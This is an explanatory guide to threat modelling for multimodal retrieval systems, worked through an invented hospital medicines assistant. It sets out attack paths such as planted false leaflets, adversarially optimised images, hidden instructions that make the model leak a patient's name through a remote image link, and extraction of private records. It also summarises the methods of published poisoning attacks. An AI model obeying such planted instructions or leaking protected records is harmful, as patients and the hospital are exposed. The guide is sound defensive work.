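# Threat modelling and control selection for systems that retrieve and cite text, images, audio and video

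## How a system retrieves and cites text, images, audio and video

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches material from an outside store, or corpus, and gives it to a language model along with the user's question. The corpus may hold text, images, audio and video from an organisation's own files, its suppliers or the open web. The model writes an answer, and the system shows the reader where it came from, for instance a page number or a moment in a recording. An operator can add material to the corpus every day, including material newer than the model's training data, and readers can check the cited sources themselves.

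Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to attack the system. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can steer the answer by altering the fetched material, without touching the model or the user's question. Threat modelling starts with a map of the system and then sets down, before anyone attacks, who could do this, by what route and with what harm, so that the operator can choose controls.

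### An invented hospital medicines assistant

In an invented example, a hospital gives its doctors, nurses and pharmacists a medicines assistant. They type questions about drugs, and the assistant searches five kinds of source and answers with citations. It can display links and show images stored on outside servers. It cannot take any other action, such as prescribing, ordering stock, sending messages or editing a record.

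| Source | Who can write to it | What a citation points to |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' web pages | Manufacturers, their web contractors, anyone who breaks into the sites | A page |
| Leaflets and package photographs | Suppliers with an account on the hospital's upload portal | A page or an image |
| Recorded briefings | Hospital pharmacists, and guest speakers whose words end up on the recording | A timestamp |
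| Training videos | The hospital's education team and outside producers | A timestamp |
| Private incident reports | Any member of staff who files one | A page |

The incident reports describe medication errors and name patients and staff. Only the medicines-safety team may read them in full, but the system may use their lessons to answer anyone. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge, which a system may use to support an answer but may disclose only as far as a disclosure policy allows.

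A nurse asks whether she can crush a slow-release tablet for a patient with a feeding tube. The manufacturer forbids this in its leaflet because crushing the tablet would release the whole dose at once. The process that lets the system find that answer starts weeks before she asks, when the leaflet enters the corpus.

### Collection and conversion

During collection, a crawler copies the manufacturers' pages, suppliers upload files through the portal, and staff add recordings and reports. Software then prepares each file for search, mostly by cutting it into pieces.

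*Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Drushchak, Polyakovska and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this step, built over 36 documents and 82 video manuals for computer servers. The software extracted the text, tables and pictures from each PDF, and a language model summarised each table and described each picture. For each video, speech recognition produced a transcript, and a second program selected keyframes (still images taken where the scene changes) and removed near-duplicates. The language model then described each keyframe, with the words spoken within 10 to 30 seconds of it as context.

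Short pieces of audio or video let a citation point to the exact moment, while long ones keep more context. Amazon Web Services' *Create a knowledge base for multimodal content* gives a default length of five seconds and allows one to 30. A five-second piece of a pharmacist's briefing may include the words "never crush these" but not the name of the tablet.

One way to make images and recordings searchable is to turn them into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the printed words in a picture, a captioning model describes the rest, and speech recognition transcribes what people say. The survey *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG* (2026) notes that this lets an operator index the resulting text beside ordinary documents and keep an existing text search system.

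The other option is to embed each item directly, without first converting it to text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Some models place text, images, audio and video in one shared embedding space, so a typed question can match a photograph directly. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model of this kind in *Gemini Embedding 2*. It accepts audio without a transcript but takes at most 120 seconds of video, six images or six PDF pages at a time, so long recordings still have to be split.

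Converting media to text and using a shared-space model both have limitations. According to AWS's *Choosing your multimodal processing approach*, conversion extracts the labels from a technical diagram but misses the visual relationships, and on its own it does not let users search with a picture. Nova, Amazon's shared-space model, suits visual matching but cannot usefully process speech, so AWS recommends conversion for meetings and training videos. With Nova alone, the hospital's recorded briefings would be nearly unsearchable.

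That weakness comes from the product rather than the approach. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's model, compared direct audio with transcription on spoken questions. Direct audio scored 73.99 and transcription 70.40 on a measure that rises as the first correct document moves nearer the top of ten results. The gap widened to five points when the question and the documents were in different languages. The paper attributes the gap to the transcriber having to commit to one reading of an unclear sound, since a wrong word then misdirects the whole search. However, Google was testing its own model, and only the questions were spoken while the documents were text, so the result does not show how well such a model finds a remark inside an hour-long briefing. *Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy and Hoque, 2026) adds that the leading text, image and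 video models built on vision-language systems do not support audio at all. A buyer should ask specifically whether a product can search speech, because one that accepts sound files may not.

For pictures, the evidence leans towards direct embedding. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found a 32% relative gain in retrieval precision over text summaries of images, on a small set of 40 questions about company earnings. Some of the advantage of direct embedding may come from bad transcription in the text-based alternative. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) kept the retriever fixed and changed only the OCR, and retrieval accuracy rose by double digits, but text-based search stayed well behind on questions that depend on seeing the page. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) suggests combining the two methods. Page images found more of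 the relevant pages but also brought in more irrelevant ones, and taking the top five results from each method improved on both counts. The medicines assistant also uses both methods. It transcribes the briefings and videos, reads leaflets as text, and embeds package photographs and keyframes directly.

Staff can read a transcript and search it for suspicious sentences, which they can't do with a list of numbers. But a transcript is a second version of the recording, and the model may read only the transcript while the citation points the nurse to the original recording.

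### Indexing and similarity

The index stores each embedding with metadata. In AWS's *Build a knowledge base for multimodal content*, the metadata include the original file's location and type and, for audio and video, timestamps. The operator can also have the system copy the original files in case someone changes or deletes them. *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026) describes a Google service that records a page number for every indexed piece, which page-level citation requires. The service also lets developers attach labels, such as "status: Final", and filter searches by label.

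When the nurse submits her question, the same embedding model turns it into numbers. The retriever, the component that picks the corpus items closest to a question, then compares her embedding with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with the question at (1, 0), item A at (0.6, 0.8) and item B at (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. A scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and B scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so B ranks first. Doubling every entry of A would leave its score at 0.6, because the score depends only on the directions of the embeddings.

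Real embeddings work the same way but have more entries; the Google model produces 3,072. The formula doesn't account for truth, date or authorship, so a page that wrongly permits crushing can be as close to the nurse's question as the leaflet that forbids it.

Scores across media need extra care. *M³KG-RAG* (2025) warns of a "modality gap": in many shared spaces, the distance from a text to a picture is not on the same scale as the distance from a text to a text, and a search across media can return off-topic items. A photograph at 0.5 may be a better match than a paragraph at 0.6. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, allow for this in their general definition of retrieval over several media. The system selects every item d in the corpus D whose score passes a threshold τ for its own medium M,

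X = { d in D : s(q, d) ≥ τ_M }

and the model G then writes the response r = G(q, X) from the question q and the selected set X. Many systems take a fixed number of items instead. Drushchak and colleagues took the ten best pieces of text and the five best of each other kind.

### From ranked items to a cited answer

A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder or discard items the retriever picked. Software joins the operator's instructions, the nurse's question and the remaining items into one sequence, which is the model's input. Drushchak and colleagues searched over small pieces of text but gave the model the larger passages around them, so the model also read sentences that had not themselves matched the question.

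The generator, the model that writes the answer from the question and the retrieved items, sometimes directs the search as well. In *OmniRAG-Agent* (2026), which answers questions about long videos, the generator writes search queries over several rounds, some for sampled frames and some for timestamped transcript segments. The results of one round can shape the queries in the next, so one false item can affect what the system retrieves later.

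In the last step, the system displays the answer to the nurse: "No, do not crush this tablet", with a link to page 3 of the leaflet and another to a moment in a training video. AWS's service returns a reference to the complete file with start and end times, and the hospital's application has to play the right segment. An error in playback would show the nurse the wrong part of the video, even if the rest of the system had cited the right one.

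These systems also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Drushchak and colleagues ran 116 questions three times each, and their system retrieved 97.0% of the correct sources for tables, 82.8% for text, 69.4% for images and 29.3% for video. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. The hospital should measure its own figures before it goes live, or it will have no way to tell an attack on its training videos from ordinary retrieval errors.

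### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where material written by someone outside the operator's control enters the system. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, mark one boundary at collection, where an outsider's document can enter and stay in storage, and another at the model's input, where retrieved passages join the prompt. Users' questions also cross a trust boundary.

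At collection, Nouyep and colleagues grade sources as internal, authenticated or open. The manufacturers' web pages are open. The supplier portal is harder to grade, because a login identifies the account that uploaded a leaflet but does not show whether the leaflet is correct, and Nouyep and colleagues class untrusted third-party suppliers as open. The briefings appear internal, except when a guest speaks. The hospital cannot rely on search software to make these distinctions. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) observes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which stores and compares embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. Anyone who crosses this trust boundary can attempt poisoning, which means placing false or engineered material in the corpus so that it is retrieved and changes answers.

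A person can do harm without write access, just by asking questions. A curious employee, or a thief with an employee's password, can try to extract the text of incident reports. They can also attempt membership inference, working out from the answers whether a particular report is in the corpus.

The model receives the supplier's words in the same sequence as the hospital's instructions. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved material as if its operator or user had given them. The leaflet may have passed an upload check months earlier, when nobody knew which question would retrieve it or what other material would appear with it. Traffic can also flow outward at the display stage, because loading a remote image makes the nurse's browser contact an outside server.

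### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack's effectiveness as an attack success rate, the share of attempts under stated conditions in which the attacker gets the intended result. To interpret the rate, readers first need to know which result it counts. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports one rate for malicious image-text pairs that reach the top-ranked candidates and another for questions to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) also measures retrieval and answers separately.

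Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester plants a false leaflet and asks the system 100 versions of the nurse's question. The attack gets the leaflet retrieved 90 times and changes the answer to "yes, crush it" 45 times. A generator that weighed conflicting leaflets better would reduce the number of changed answers but not the number of retrievals. A good filter on retrieved items would reduce both.

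An attack success rate reported without qualification usually refers to the answer. *Confundo* (2026), for example, measures the percentage of questions that produce the designated wrong answer. On one system built with the Llama 3 8B model, it reports 88% for its own attack and 54% for an earlier one. Because the rate depends on both the attack and the system, a hospital cannot treat it as a property of the system alone. The rate also depends on which questions are tested. *MM-PoisonRAG* dropped every question the model could answer without retrieval, which left 125 of 229 in one test set and 1,261 of 2,511 in the other. This probably raises the rate, since the model has little knowledge of its own that would contradict a false item.

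Refusals can distort the figure in the opposite direction. As *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out, the common definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can report an attack success rate near zero by declining to answer most questions. None of the papers it reviewed gave the share of refusals. A medicines assistant that refused every question about crushing tablets would get a perfect score without helping ward staff.

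A defence can also block the attacks it was built for and still leave the reader worse off. In one experiment in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), the defence TrustRAG suppressed six of the seven attacks that worked by combining a planted passage with genuine evidence. Yet the number of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 27 without the defence to 37 with it.

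## Listing the attack paths

An attack path runs from an attacker's access, through an input and a weakness, to a harmful outcome. "A supplier uploads a false leaflet" describes only the beginning of a path, because it leaves out the weakness that lets the leaflet into an answer and the harm to the patient. The hospital needs to write down the whole path because the best place for a control may be far from where the attacker got in. It also needs a procedure clear enough that two people who follow it separately will produce much the same list.

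### From a diagram to single steps

Listing the attack paths starts with a data-flow diagram. Boxes stand for programs and stores, arrows for the data that pass between them, and dashed lines for trust boundaries. In the diagram for the medicines assistant, one row of boxes runs from the five sources through collection and conversion to the index. Another runs from the user's question through the retriever, the reranker and the generator to the screen. The hospital labels each arrow with the medium it carries (text, image, audio or video) and the people who can write to it.

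Wherever an arrow crosses a dashed line, the hospital asks five questions. Here are the answers for two of the crossings.

| Question | Supplier portal | Question box |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write or query here? | Anyone with a supplier's account, or a thief who steals one | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists, or a thief with a staff password |
| In which medium? | Text and photographs | Typed text |
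| At which stage does the input take effect? | Retrieval and generation, perhaps months after the upload | Retrieval and generation, at once |
| Which weakness does it use? | The portal checks the account but not the leaflet | The assistant draws on incident reports that the user may not read in full |
| What outcome follows? | A nurse crushes a slow-release tablet | A member of staff learns which colleague made an error |

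Asking about the medium often splits one source into several rows. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey of attacks on text, image, video and audio, warns that a model that handles all four inherits the vulnerabilities of each. A leaflet's text and a package photograph arrive through the same portal, but they are prepared by different software and can be affected by different faults.

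People easily assign an attack to the wrong stage, because an input can do damage far from where it entered. Nouyep and colleagues divide a RAG system into 11 modules and treat the software that prepares and indexes files as internal, with no attack surface of its own. An attacker can still reach that software through a file that enters earlier. A guest speaker at a briefing has no direct access to the hospital's speech recogniser, but if it mistranscribes a drug name the speaker says, the index will contain a false sentence.

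The hospital should describe each weakness as a fault it could fix, such as "no pharmacist compares a new leaflet with the previous version", rather than as a general problem it can't act on, such as "suppliers sometimes make false claims". The outcome should state what happens to a person. If the row stops at "the assistant gives a wrong answer", readers can't tell whether the answer concerned a fatal dose or the colour of a box.

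The list goes out of date whenever the hospital adds a source, a medium or a function. Suppose the hospital starts letting staff attach a photograph to a question, so that a nurse can ask about a loose tablet found on a ward. The question box then accepts images as well as text, and someone could alter an image to steer the search. The hospital therefore repeats the five questions for that crossing and adds a row to the list.

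### Joining steps into chains

Some bad outcomes need several steps, none of which looks serious alone. To find these outcomes, the hospital writes beside each step what the attacker must already have and what they gain from it. Two steps can be linked when the earlier one provides what the later one requires. Ten steps make 90 ordered pairs, but this rule quickly eliminates most of them.

In one attack path, a thief steals a supplier's password, uses it to log in to the portal, and uploads a leaflet containing a hidden instruction. When a nurse later asks about the drug, the retriever picks both the leaflet and an incident report that names a patient. The model follows the instruction and puts the patient's name into the web address of a remote image. When the nurse's browser loads the image, it sends the name to the thief's server.

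"A supplier loses a password" and "the assistant displays remote images" would probably both rank low on a list of single steps, but together they disclose a patient's record. The hospital can also use the chain to see where it could intervene. Blocking remote images would break this chain and every other one that sends data out by the same route.

Some published attacks also combine steps. Xu and colleagues describe PIDP-Attack, which plants passages in the corpus and adds words to the user's question. A hospital that examined its collection stage and its question box separately could miss the combination.

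Working backwards also helps, from an outcome the hospital fears to the steps that could produce it. A chain of steps is long enough once it ends with someone being harmed or getting private material they should not have.

### What SLOT adds

The hospital can compare its list with published catalogues to find kinds of attack its staff missed. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 works, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. It sorts them with a scheme called SLOT, named after its four labels.

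S is the surface, the point where the attacker acts, and L is the layer, the matching point where a defence acts. O is the attacker's objective, which may be to change what the system tells people (integrity), stop it from answering (availability) or obtain protected knowledge (confidentiality). T is the target. Under T1, the attacker knows the exact questions or records in advance, such as the nurse's question about crushing one tablet. Under T2, the attacker wants either to affect answers to questions nobody has asked yet, for example by making every answer about one manufacturer's drugs more favourable, or to extract as much of an unknown corpus as possible.

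The table gives the number of works whose main attack or defence acts at each point.

| Point in the system | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus, before retrieval (S1, L1) | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval (S2, L2) | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved material in the model's input (S3, L3) | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private knowledge (S4, L4) | 16 | 19 |

Part of the gap between attacks and defences in the corpus row is real. Of the four defences there, two record where material came from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps only after the answer has appeared. But the counting rule exaggerates the gap, because Xu and colleagues file each work under the first point where it acts. An attack that plants a page containing hidden instructions counts under the corpus, although the instructions take effect in the model's input. A filter that removes the same page after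 retrieval counts under retrieval. Many of the 33 defences in the two middle rows therefore address some of the 38 attacks in the corpus row.

Many of those later defences look for planted text that reads oddly or stands apart from the other retrieved passages, so they may miss newer attacks, which use fluent text that fits the corpus. The counting rule does not explain another gap, in the targets covered. T2 accounts for 31 of the 64 attacks but only two of the 56 defences and one of the 15 evaluations. A hospital that tests its assistant with a fixed set of questions would repeat this pattern.

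The counts also depend on how the survey chose its works. A language model screened the search results down to 552 eligible works. Experts selected 132 of these, and three more came from references in those works. Other experts might have made a selection with different proportions, and Xu and colleagues describe the numbers as structural patterns rather than exact measurements of the field.

Other surveys divide the same attacks differently. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 papers and sorts attacks by whether they target the database, the retriever or the generator. It places membership inference with the generator because the attack works from the model's answers, while SLOT groups it with other ways of extracting private knowledge. The hospital should therefore record the whole path and treat any survey's label as a cross-reference.

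SLOT has no label for medium, so an altered photograph and a false paragraph can receive the same tags. The survey describes attacks that change answers through images, but the only attacks it includes that involve speech come from a study of extracting private information. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the survey for ideas about how a briefing or a training video could be misused.

### A catalogue that adapts to the system

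Nouyep and colleagues built their meta-model, a set of rules for describing any system's security, to connect an attack with its cause and effect. It describes a chain in which a type of RAG system exposes surfaces, surfaces enable attacks, attacks exploit weaknesses and generate risks, and risks affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mitigations attach to the risks they reduce, and preventive ones also attach to the weaknesses they remove. Software rejects any attack entry that lacks a surface, a weakness or a risk, and any risk entry that lacks an effect.

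The catalogue draws on 43 publications and lists 8 surfaces, 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations. In one of its chains, the surface is document collection and the attack is corpus poisoning. The weakness is CWE-345, which in MITRE's public numbering of software weaknesses means that a program does not sufficiently check whether data are authentic. The resulting risk, R8, affects integrity, and the catalogue lists 11 mitigations for it. The hospital's false leaflet follows the same chain, except that it ends with a patient.

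An operator does not have to read all 41 risks with equal care. The catalogue comes with a filter that takes six facts about a system and works as follows:

1. Give every risk the label "normal".
2. Go through a table of rules, each of which tests one fact about the system.
3. Where a test succeeds, relabel the risks that the rule names as "eliminated" (impossible here), "mitigated" (less likely here) or "aggravated" (more damaging here). One rule instead adds a surface, along with any risks the catalogue holds for it.
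4. Return every risk except the eliminated ones, with its label.

Nouyep and colleagues tried this on a fictional online shop whose search engine handles images as well as text. The table below compares the shop with the medicines assistant, assuming that the assistant treats each question separately and uses a model in a commercial cloud.

| Fact tested | Rule | Online shop | Medicines assistant |
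|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Without a knowledge graph, eliminate one risk; without non-text media, eliminate four | Multimodal, no graph: one eliminated | Multimodal, no graph: one eliminated |
| Source of documents | If internal, mitigate four poisoning risks | Open: no change | Open: no change |
| Network exposure | If isolated, eliminate two risks | Public: no change | Internal: no change |
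| Memory of earlier questions | If none, eliminate one risk | Has memory: no change | No memory: one eliminated |
| Location of the model | If wholly or partly in the cloud, aggravate three confidentiality risks | Cloud: three aggravated | Cloud: three aggravated |
| Ability to take actions | If present, add a surface | Absent: no change | Absent: no change |
| **Risks that remain** | | **40 of 41** | **39 of 41** |

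The filter removes very little in either case. Nouyep and colleagues reply that it is mainly useful for telling risks apart, but 37 of the shop's 40 remaining risks are still labelled "normal". For an open system that handles several media, the output works better as a checklist than as a priority ranking.

The filter also accepts only one value for each fact, but the hospital's five sources differ. The hospital's recorded briefings are mostly internal and its manufacturers' pages are open, so a single run has to treat everything as open. Running the filter once for each source would be more useful. A similar problem would arise with a system that searched a knowledge graph built from videos. It would have to be classed as either graph-based or multimodal, and the filter would leave out the risks of the other type.

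The catalogue contains no chains of attacks, because Nouyep and colleagues modelled each attack separately. An operator using it would find the hidden instruction and the leak of private material, but would have to work out the link between them alone. One person extracted all the entries from the publications, and nobody checked whether a second person would extract the same ones. The researchers have not yet tried the catalogue on a working system or with practitioners.

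Coverage of images, audio and video is thin. Only four of the 41 risks apply only to multimodal systems, and a single attack surface covers every kind of non-text input. Most of the medicines assistant's attack paths involve an image or a recording, so the hospital needs its own rows for them.

Five risks have no mitigation in the catalogue:

- False entries in a knowledge graph.
- "Silver noise", planted material that dilutes the useful evidence.
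- Conflicts between retrieved passages.
- Covert advertising in answers.
- A form of denial of service that the catalogue calls "white DoS".

The hospital has no knowledge graph, but the other four apply to it. Three of them concern the answer itself, which is the least protected asset in the catalogue, with no mitigation for a quarter of its 12 risks. Defences may still exist elsewhere. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed about three times as many works, mention RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and might catch some conflicts between passages. Where the catalogue lists no mitigation, the hospital should look in other sources before it accepts the risk.

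### Four more aids

**STRIDE**, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, predates language models. It lists six threats to check for in every part of a data-flow diagram: pretending to be another person (spoofing), altering data (tampering), denying having done something (repudiation), reading private data (information disclosure), stopping the service (denial of service) and gaining powers one should not have (elevation of privilege). Of the six, RAG surveys tend to leave out repudiation. If a supplier denies uploading a leaflet that harmed a patient, the hospital will need records that show who uploaded it. STRIDE fits poorly where an authorised person supplies false content, since a supplier who uploads a wrong leaflet under its own name has not impersonated anyone or altered anyone else's data.

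**OWASP**, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project released the current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more powers than it needs. Supply chain risks are fourth and data or model poisoning fifth, followed by unbounded consumption and misinformation. The last three entries cover exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and poor handling of the model's output. According to the security company Invicti, the prompt injection entry now includes attacks that cross from one medium to another, which makes it more relevant to a system that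 reads images.

The hospital can go down the ten entries and write either a path or a reason why none applies. Under "Supply chain", for example, it can note that the speech recogniser and the embedding model also come from outside suppliers. The hospital covers those in its ordinary software checks and gives them no letter in the table below. But it should not copy OWASP's order, because the list serves every kind of application, and *Infosecurity Magazine's Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents. Nouyep and colleagues checked their catalogue against the 2025 edition and found that the catalogue covered seven entries fully, two partially and unbounded consumption not at all.

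**MITRE ATLAS** is a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies and mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a change to monthly releases, so the hospital should note the date of the version it used. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique as "feasible" (shown in research), "demonstrated" (shown in an exercise on a realistic system) or "realized" (used by a real attacker), as defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Its entry for poisoning, as given in MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning*, includes both false information and malicious instructions. The hospital keeps these separate because a fact-check that exposes a false dose may miss an instruction. The entry also refers to a separate technique for finding out what a system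 indexes, which is an early step in many attack chains.

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk matrix that matches eleven risks with thirteen mitigations. It highlights data exposure that requires no false document or crafted question. An outside company that computes the embeddings receives the entire corpus, and one that runs the generator receives each question with the retrieved passages. The matrix also includes a "blind spot" risk for undiscovered attacks, which the paper suggests limiting by collecting less data and granting less access.

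Ammann and colleagues consider corpus poisoning irrelevant when only trusted administrators can change the data. Nouyep and colleagues instead rate it as less likely for internal sources. Their rule is safer for the hospital, because an attacker can steal an administrator's password and a trusted pharmacist can upload a recording in which a guest gets something wrong.

### Ten paths for the medicines assistant

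After these checks, the hospital's list has ten paths, lettered A to J. Seven (A to D and F to H) begin in the corpus, path E begins with the question, and path I extracts private knowledge. Path J has no surface of its own in SLOT because it takes effect when the reader sees the citation. It can follow from any path that corrupts an answer, and it can also happen without an attacker.

Each row gives one typical outcome, but a path may have others. For instance, a planted page that made the assistant refuse to answer would still belong to path A.

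| Path | Who could start it | Where it takes effect | Weakness | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** False text page | A supplier, or anyone who controls a manufacturer's website | Retrieval and generation | Similarity scores ignore truth and authorship | A nurse crushes a slow-release tablet and the patient receives the whole dose at once |
| **B.** Altered photograph | A supplier, or a thief with its password | Retrieval and generation | Nobody compares the photograph with the real package | A pharmacist dispenses the wrong strength |
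| **C.** False caption or metadata on a genuine image | A supplier or a web contractor | Indexing and generation | The system trusts the text stored with an image | Staff mistake one drug for another |
| **D.** One image built to match most questions | A supplier, or a thief with its password | Retrieval | One item can rank highly for unrelated questions | Wards receive wrong advice on many drugs |
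| **E.** Altered image submitted with a question | A user, or whoever gave the user the image | Retrieval | Small changes to an image can change what it matches | A nurse gives a patient a wrongly identified tablet |
| **F.** Instruction hidden in a page or picture | Anyone who could start A or B | Generation | The model reads retrieved material together with the hospital's instructions | A patient's details leave the hospital |
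| **G.** Recording whose transcript differs from what people hear | A guest speaker, or anyone who can alter the file | Conversion | The model reads the transcript and nobody compares it with the sound | A doctor prescribes a dose that the speaker never recommended |
| **H.** Video that misleads through its frames or subtitles | An outside producer | Conversion and generation | The system samples a few frames and trusts the subtitles | A nurse prepares an infusion incorrectly |
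| **I.** Repeated questions that draw out private records | A curious employee, or a thief with a staff password | Retrieval and generation | Nobody adds up what a series of answers discloses | A colleague learns about a patient's treatment or a nurse's error |
| **J.** Citation that lends false authority | Anyone who can corrupt an answer, or nobody at all | Display | Nobody checks that the cited source supports the claim | A doctor accepts a wrong dose because a manufacturer's leaflet appears beneath it |

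## False text and images that the system retrieves

Paths A to E work through the search step. In all but E, an attacker plants an item in the corpus. That item can hurt a patient only if the retriever returns it for a question somebody asks and it then changes the generator's answer.

### The two conditions

Researchers have worked with these conditions since PoisonedRAG, an attack on text-only systems that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. *Poisoned-MRAG* extends the attack to pictures and writes the conditions out. Let Q be the question, P the planted item, A the attacker's chosen answer and G the generator:

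Retrieval: sim(Q, P) > sim(Q, D) for every genuine item D in the corpus

Generation: G(Q, P) = A

PoisonedRAG builds its passage in two parts. The first echoes the question, which brings the passage close to the question in the embedding space so that the system retrieves it. The second supports the false answer so that the model gives that answer.

The retrieval condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because a system that reads the three best items will also read a planted leaflet ranked third. The generation condition is too lenient. It tests the planted item alone, but a working system usually supplies it alongside genuine passages that may contradict it, so a false leaflet can pass the test on the attacker's own computer and still fail in the hospital.

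### One short document

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limits the attacker to a single document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the target question, its correct answer and the false answer to promote, but cannot see the retriever, the generator or the rest of the corpus. A dishonest supplier would be in much the same position. The word limit is also realistic, because software splits a leaflet into pieces of about that length.

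Attacks that work within these limits differ mainly in how they make the false answer believable.

| Attack | How the passage argues | What a false leaflet might claim |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one-document version | It states the false answer | Nurses may crush the tablet |
| AuthChain | It cites invented experts or institutions | A hospital study found crushing safe |
| CorruptRAG | It presents the correct answer as out of date | The warning applied to an older tablet |
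| Zhurekbay and colleagues | It names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason | The warning is a common misunderstanding |

Earlier attackers tended to avoid mentioning the correct answer, since doing so might lead the model to answer correctly from its training. Zhurekbay and colleagues instead mentioned the correct answer and denied it. They compared their attack with four published ones on three sets of general-knowledge questions, eight models and five defences. Theirs had the highest success rate on all three sets with Mistral-7B, a small open model, but other attacks did better on some of the other models. Removing the denial weakened the attack more than removing any other part of the passage they tested. Every defence lowered success rates, but each still let some attacks through in some settings.

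A hospital that tests its assistant only with blunt false statements could therefore overrate its ability to reject false text. The model might reject "nurses may crush this tablet" but accept a false leaflet that explains why the old warning no longer applies. Manufacturers sometimes revise their warnings, so the hospital cannot identify a false revision from its wording alone, and someone has to check with the manufacturer.

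The success rates may be somewhat too high because Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. A passage that presents the correct and false answers side by side seems especially likely to lead to such a response.

### Pictures built to match questions

*MM-PoisonRAG* covers two attacks that use planted pictures. In a targeted attack, each picture and its caption support one false answer to one question, as in path B. In a global attack, the system retrieves the same few pictures for every question, which spoils the answers, as in path D.

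The test system's retriever compares each typed question with the stored pictures. In most runs the retriever is CLIP, a 2021 model that represents text and images in a shared space. In some runs a vision-language model then reranks the five best pictures, with or without their captions, and keeps one or two. A vision-language model also writes the answer. The questions come from two public datasets, MultimodalQA, where each question has one relevant picture, and WebQA, where many questions have two.

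For the targeted attack without access to the system, GPT-4 invents a false answer and a caption, and an image generator draws a picture to fit. An attacker who has the retriever can go further and adjust the picture's pixels:

maximise cos(f_I(I), f_T(Q)), subject to ‖I − I₀‖ ≤ ε

f_I and f_T are the parts of the retriever that turn pictures and text into embeddings, I₀ is the original picture, and ε limits how far the adjustment can change it. The adjustment raises the cosine similarity between the picture and the question while the picture still looks ordinary to a person.

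The global attack replaces this single similarity with the sum of the similarities to all the questions. It works because questions cluster in one region of the shared space and pictures in another, so a picture placed among the questions can be closer to all of them than any genuine picture is. Suppose two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the genuine picture for each scores 0.6. A planted picture halfway between the questions, at about (0.95, 0.32), scores about 0.95 with both and ranks first in both searches.

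The results depend heavily on what the attacker can reach.

| Attack | Access | Planted items | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | None | One per question | The attacker's answer to 46.4% of questions |
| Targeted | Retriever | One per question | The attacker's answer to 56.8% of questions |
| Global | Retriever | Five for all questions | Accuracy on MultimodalQA down from 59.2% to 8.8% |
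| Global | Retriever, reranker and generator | One for all questions | Accuracy on WebQA down from 22.7% to 0% |

The 46.4% success rate comes from a setup that favours the attacker, in which the reranker also read the attacker's captions. Without a reranker, the same attack succeeded on 22.4% of MultimodalQA questions with one generator and 26.4% with the other. When a weaker model, Mistral-7B, wrote the captions, the success rate never exceeded 21.6%.

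On WebQA, the targeted attack did poorly even when the attacker had access to the retriever. In one run the retriever picked 99.8% of the planted pictures, yet the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0% of the questions. The generator read two items per question there, and *MM-PoisonRAG* suggests that the genuine item gave it a chance to recover.

The fall to 0%, though the most dramatic result, is the least relevant to most operators. The attacker needed access to the internal workings of all three models, and the system answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly even before the attack. The system also used one model, Qwen-VL-Chat, as both reranker and generator. With LLaVA as the reranker instead, the single picture cut accuracy on MultimodalQA only from 51.2% to 46.4%. Using two different models did not help against the five-picture attack, which cut the same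 mixed system's accuracy from 51.2% to 8.8%.

Keeping the retriever's name secret gives limited protection. Targeted pictures made for CLIP also worked on two other retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, so an attacker can make pictures using a public model, and they may work on the hospital's retriever if the two are similar. The global pictures worked less well on other retrievers.

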